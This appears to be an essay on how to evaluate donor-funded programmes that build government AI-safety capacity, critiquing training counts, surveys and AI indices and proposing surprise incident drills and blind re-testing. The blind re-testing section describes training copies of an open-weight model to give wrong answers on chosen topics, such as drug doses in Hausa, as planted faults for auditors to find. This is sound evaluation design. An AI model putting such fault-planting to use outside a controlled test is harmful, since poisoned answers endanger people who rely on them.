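### Why most reports stop at outputs

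Organisers know how many people they trained as soon as a course ends. The US-ASEAN Business Council held an AI workshop for Philippine officials on 13 April 2026, and two days later *Gov’t pushes practical AI adoption training* (Virata, 2026) reported that more than 180 people from 64 agencies had attended. Finding out whether those agencies handle AI more safely would take a year or more. By then, the grant has often ended and some of the trainees have changed jobs.

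Counting programmes can hide differences in what they cover. In the OECD's *Adopting and Governing AI in Government*, 32 of 36 countries report training programmes that support AI in government, but fewer offer training for specific activities such as policymaking.

Impact is much harder to measure because serious incidents are rare and nobody can observe the ones that didn't happen. Better oversight can also raise the number of recorded incidents, as with COVID-19 deaths. Counts also differ widely between databases. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to a summary of Stanford's AI Index in ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which uses the OECD's monitor of news reports, gives 7,979 for 2024 through October.

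The OECD figure had been 366 in 2022. In the index, this 22-fold rise counts as a sign that the situation is getting more severe, but press coverage of AI also rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A donor who used these numbers to look for a programme's effect would mostly be measuring changes in press coverage.

Organisations may have little reason to measure their programmes more thoroughly. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2026) found that UNESCO, which trains officials and assesses countries' readiness for AI, had improved its evaluations but was not yet systematically using the findings in its planning. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the many instruments meant to build ethics and human rights into AI rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

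### What $2 million buys

Suppose a programme costs $2 million and trains 200 officials. Two years later 60 percent of them still work in government, and half of those have jobs where they can use what they learned. That leaves 60 people. Some of them might have learned the same things anyway, from a free online course or a colleague. If 15 would have, the programme added only 45. (All these numbers are invented.)

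| Who counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone trained | 200 | $10,000 |
| Still in government | 120 | $16,700 |
| In a relevant post | 60 | $33,300 |
| Would not have learned it otherwise | 45 | $44,400 |

Whether $33,300 per useful trainee is good value depends on what the trainees do. If the 45 people complete 20 evaluations in two years and their ministries act on eight, the programme has paid $250,000 for each evaluation that led to a change. That could be good value if one of the eight stopped a medical hotline from giving ten dangerous answers a day, but poor value if they all led only to trivial changes, such as corrected spelling.

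The choice of indicator also affects how managers run the programme. If they chose trainees more carefully, so that three-quarters of those who stayed held relevant posts, the programme would produce 90 useful people instead of 60, at no extra cost. Without more careful selection, it would have to train 300 officials instead of 200 to produce 90. A donor who counts only officials trained would see no improvement in the first case and a 50 percent improvement in the second.

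### What published evaluations measured

The largest published account is Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus In Action* (2025), which covers a set of free online courses and tools for public servants. Apolitical runs the Campus, whose funders include Google's philanthropic arm. By July 2025, more than 62,000 people in 125 countries had enrolled in the courses, and those who gave a rating put their likelihood of recommending a course at 8.6 out of 10 on average. The report doesn't give the number of ratings, and people who dislike a voluntary course often leave before they are asked for one. Its headline figure of 100,000 public servants includes everyone who used the tools and content on the Campus's site. Apolitical (2026) reports that the Campus's count had reached 500,000 by May 2026.

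Two of the Campus's success stories are weaker than they look. The United Arab Emirates made one introductory course mandatory for more than 54,000 federal employees, and 50.5 percent of those enrolled had finished it after two months. Apolitical calls this a striking example of momentum, but nearly half had not yet finished. In Kenya, a man who had taken a course ran sessions for young public servants, many of whom feared that AI would take their jobs. A headline quotes him as saying that at least half of them changed their perspective, while the text below it gives the figure as 40 percent. The two figures may count different things, but neither comes with a sample size.

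Apolitical gives sample sizes for its polls but not response rates. In July 2025, 82 percent of 304 respondents said they used generative AI at work, and 25 percent had received training in it. If Apolitical invited all 10,000 members of its AI community, about 3 percent answered. People who join a community about AI and then answer a poll about it are probably keener on AI than other officials.

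Smaller evaluations also report participants' own assessments. LKYSPP's *AI, Ethics and Governance for Leaders* (2025) covers a three-day course run by a public policy school in Singapore. Twenty participants rated the relevance of one session, ten as good and ten as excellent, for an average of 4.5 out of 5. Civil servants trained by UNESCO in Egypt said they felt more confident about using AI safely, according to AI Spectrum India (2026).

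Measuring officials' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring their ability, because overconfident officials may check a chatbot's answers less carefully. Organisers could test ability at little expense by giving participants 20 chatbot answers before the course and 20 different ones afterwards, with dangerous mistakes in some of them, and counting how many mistakes they catch. Giving the same tests to officials on the waiting list would show how much of any improvement came from practice with the tests rather than from the course.

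Programmes that train researchers sometimes survey them about their jobs a year or more later. MATS, a programme based in Berkeley, pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them, or 46 percent, replied. Of these, 78 percent said they were working on AI alignment or control. The share among all alumni of those rounds could be anywhere from 36 to 90 percent, depending on what those who didn't reply were doing. MATS also selects people who already want to do this work, so some would have found these jobs without it. But a survey like this is still much more informative than a satisfaction score.

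None of these evaluations measures impact on risk. Most measure satisfaction or confidence, and all but the MATS survey concern courses that are largely about using AI. An excellent evaluation of the AI Campus might show that officials write better prompts and draft letters faster, but that would be very weak evidence that their government can detect a dangerous system.

### Comparing supported countries with others

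A donor could instead compare countries that received support with similar countries that did not. Suppose the average score of six supported countries rises by 8 points on a 100-point capability scale over three years, while the average of six unsupported countries rises by 5, perhaps because every government was hiring AI staff. The programme's estimated effect is then 8 − 5 = 3 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

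The estimate is right only if the supported countries would also have gained 5 points without the programme. That is doubtful if the donor picked governments that were already enthusiastic about AI, since they might have gained 7 points anyway. Countries picked just after an unusually bad score might also have gained more than 5 points without the programme, because such scores tend to recover.

The estimate is also accurate only if the comparison countries received no similar help. Anyone in their governments can take the free AI Campus courses, and another donor may be paying for advisers. If this help raised their scores, the programme's true effect is larger than 3.

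A point on the index has to mean the same thing in the countries a programme supports and in those they are compared with. If the index gives points for having a strategy and the programme paid consultants to write them, the supported countries could gain 3 points from those documents alone. The meaning of a score can also change between editions of an index. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) warns that overall scores in this second edition can't be compared with those in the first because the method changed.

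Even if all these conditions hold, twelve countries are too few to show whether the programme worked. Suppose the gains within each group have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is modest given how much aviation audit scores vary. The 95 percent confidence interval around the estimate of 3 then runs from about −3.4 to 9.4, so the programme could have done some harm or three times as much good as estimated. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points, the donor would need about 44 countries in each group.

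A single country can also account for most of the estimated effect. If five of the supported countries each gained 5.6 points and the sixth gained 20 after a reforming government took office, the average gain would still be 8. Without the sixth country, the estimated effect would be 0.6.

### What the indices count

The index that comes closest to measuring AI safety capability is the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which Chinese research institutes led by Yi Zeng published in February 2025. It scores 40 countries on twelve criteria, including AI safety laws, research papers, patents, participation in international agreements, and whether the country has an AI safety institution. The United States came first with 76.0 points and Peru last with 15.8. The index provides little information about lower-resourced states, because none of the 40 is a low-income country. South Africa is the only African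 country included, and Kenya is missing even though it belongs to the international network of testing bodies.

The index can count an institution before it has tested anything. France's entry was an agreement to set up an evaluation centre. Argentina's was a new unit in its security ministry, created to use AI to prevent and investigate crime. The unit's purpose has almost nothing to do with testing whether AI is safe, but including it may have helped Argentina rank 13th, just ahead of Italy and India. For international participation, the index counts ten events and statements. One is a 2023 statement on AI risk that individuals signed, and it is the only one of the ten for which Belgium gets credit.

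The index also lowers a country's score when more AI incidents are reported there. A country can therefore lose points because its journalists are good at finding AI failures. And nobody can properly check the index against incident counts, because the score already includes them.

The index by Adeleke and colleagues covers 135 countries, 39 of them in Africa, and relies on local researchers who had to provide a public source for every judgement. Its scoring rules are unusually transparent. For each of 17 policy topics, a country gets up to 16 points for its laws, strategies and other documents, and up to 6 for government initiatives such as programmes or new institutions. The type of document alone is worth up to 12 points, while provisions for an implementing body, a plan, a budget and monitoring together add at most one. A country with a voluntary guideline and no government initiatives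 can therefore score higher on a topic than one with three running programmes and no document.

Safety and security is one of the index's 17 topics and accounts for 3 percent of the total score. The others include gender equality, workers' rights and the rule of law. These are worth measuring, but a donor who used the total score to judge an AI safety programme would mostly be judging it on topics other than safety.

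The index also records whether governments implement their laws and policies. Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases where a law or policy was active, and in 45 percent of such cases in the Global South. The implementation rate is more useful than the average score, which was about 35 out of 100.

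According to the same announcement, the number of topics covered by the average Global South country's policies rose by 88 percent between editions, compared with 35 percent in the Global North. The gap still grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4, because the South went from 2.5 topics to 4.7 and the North from 8.2 to 11.1.

The two indices rank countries very differently. Norway is first of 135 countries on responsible AI and 28th of 40 on AI safety. Some difference is reasonable because the indices cover different subjects and periods, but neither ranking is a good guide to which countries can test a model. On responsible AI, the Kyrgyz Republic scores 51.6 and Singapore 45.2, although Singapore ran the models for the international network's ten-language test. Singapore relies heavily on voluntary guidance, which earns fewer points than binding law. Levy Yeyati (2025) also finds that leading readiness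 indices disagree with one another, and says they reward formal strategies and patents while overlooking countries that start by using AI.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes one of the best-known readiness indices. It measures how well prepared governments are to use AI in public services, according to *The Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index (GARI)* (2025). The 2023 edition ranked 193 countries. One of its ten dimensions depended only on whether a country had published a national AI strategy, so publishing one was worth about 8 points out of 100. That equals the supported countries' entire gain in the hypothetical comparison above.

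UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, launched in December 2022 at the request of its member states, gives each country a report with recommendations instead of a ranking. The country answers questions in five areas: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. The report can help a government see what it lacks, but it is less useful for comparing countries. A government can also answer many of the questions by citing a law or a statistic, without showing that anyone can do the work.

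Two other projects focus even more closely on policy. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks the AI policies and practices of 80 countries in a report of almost 1,500 pages. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the European Union, and ties each score to a specific provision in an official document. It assesses what a policy provides on paper and does not estimate whether enforcement succeeds.

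No publisher of these AI indices appears to have tested whether countries with higher scores later suffer less harm from AI, and the indices have not yet had even an imperfect test like the one COVID-19 gave the health security scores. Adeleke and colleagues had their index independently audited, but the audit covered statistical matters such as how much the rankings depend on the weights. They do cut a country's score by 4 to 10 percent if its government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to people's rights, and they found documented cases in 35 countries. But a government that silences its critics may avoid the penalty, because the researchers apply it only when there is public evidence.

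### Tests of the work itself

An unannounced exercise would measure incident response better than any index. An outside team would contact a ministry on a random working day and report a fictional fault, for example that a medical hotline had told a mother to give her baby an adult dose. One senior official would know about the exercise and could stop it. The team would record how long the staff took to reply, to identify the system responsible, to decide to suspend it, and to warn the developer and other users. Nobody would switch the hotline off, and the people scoring the responses would not know which countries had received support.

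The times could give a rough estimate of impact. Suppose a faulty hotline gives ten dangerous answers a day. If supported ministries decide to suspend it after two days and others after five, support would spare local callers about 30 dangerous answers per incident. The team should score warnings to the developer and to other countries separately, because those are what matter for global risk.

Surprise is important because staff who know the date of an exercise will prepare for it. In 2015, undercover testers reportedly got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Counting trained screeners would not have revealed this failure. The ministry exercise would start with a complaint, however, so it wouldn't show whether the ministry could notice a fault by itself.

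Blind re-testing would measure that ability. An organiser would make several copies of an open-weight model and train some of them to give wrong answers on particular subjects, such as drug doses in Hausa. The organiser would send the copies to several institutes under code names, without revealing which were faulty, then count how many faults each institute found and how many unaltered copies it wrongly flagged. Medical laboratories already use blind samples similarly to check their accuracy.

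The organiser would need to plant many faults to estimate detection rates precisely. An institute that found 7 out of 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. If it found 35 out of 50, the range would be about 55 to 82 percent. The planted faults would also have to resemble real ones, and the organiser would have to keep the faulty copies from leaking.

Several institutes should take part in the same round, because a low score by one institute could just mean that the test was hard. Including the UK's AI Security Institute would also help test the early-warning argument. If a new Nigerian team found faults that the British institute missed, that would be evidence for the argument.

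Donors could also learn a lot by randomising the order in which they support countries, since few can start everywhere at once. For example, a donor that plans to help 24 countries, eight a year, could draw lots to decide which go first. The countries still waiting would serve as a comparison group, and the lottery would make enthusiastic governments about as likely to be in one group as the other. In the 1980s, health officials in the Gambia introduced the hepatitis B vaccine area by area in random order for the same reason.

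This removes most of the bias, but the number of countries is still small. If gains vary as much as in the earlier example, the first year's comparison of eight countries with sixteen would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, larger than the 3-point effect. Comparisons in later years would help. The donor could get a more precise answer by drawing lots among ministries instead. With five ministries in each country and half of them starting first, it could compare 60 ministries with 60 others, and the margin would fall to about 1.8 points if their scores varied as much as the countries' did. However, officials in different ministries talk to each other, so some of the benefit would reach ministries that were still waiting, and the programme would look less effective than it was.

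Some donors will refuse to draw lots because they want to help an ally first. They can still help the ally first if they draw lots for the other countries and the evaluators leave the ally out of the comparison.
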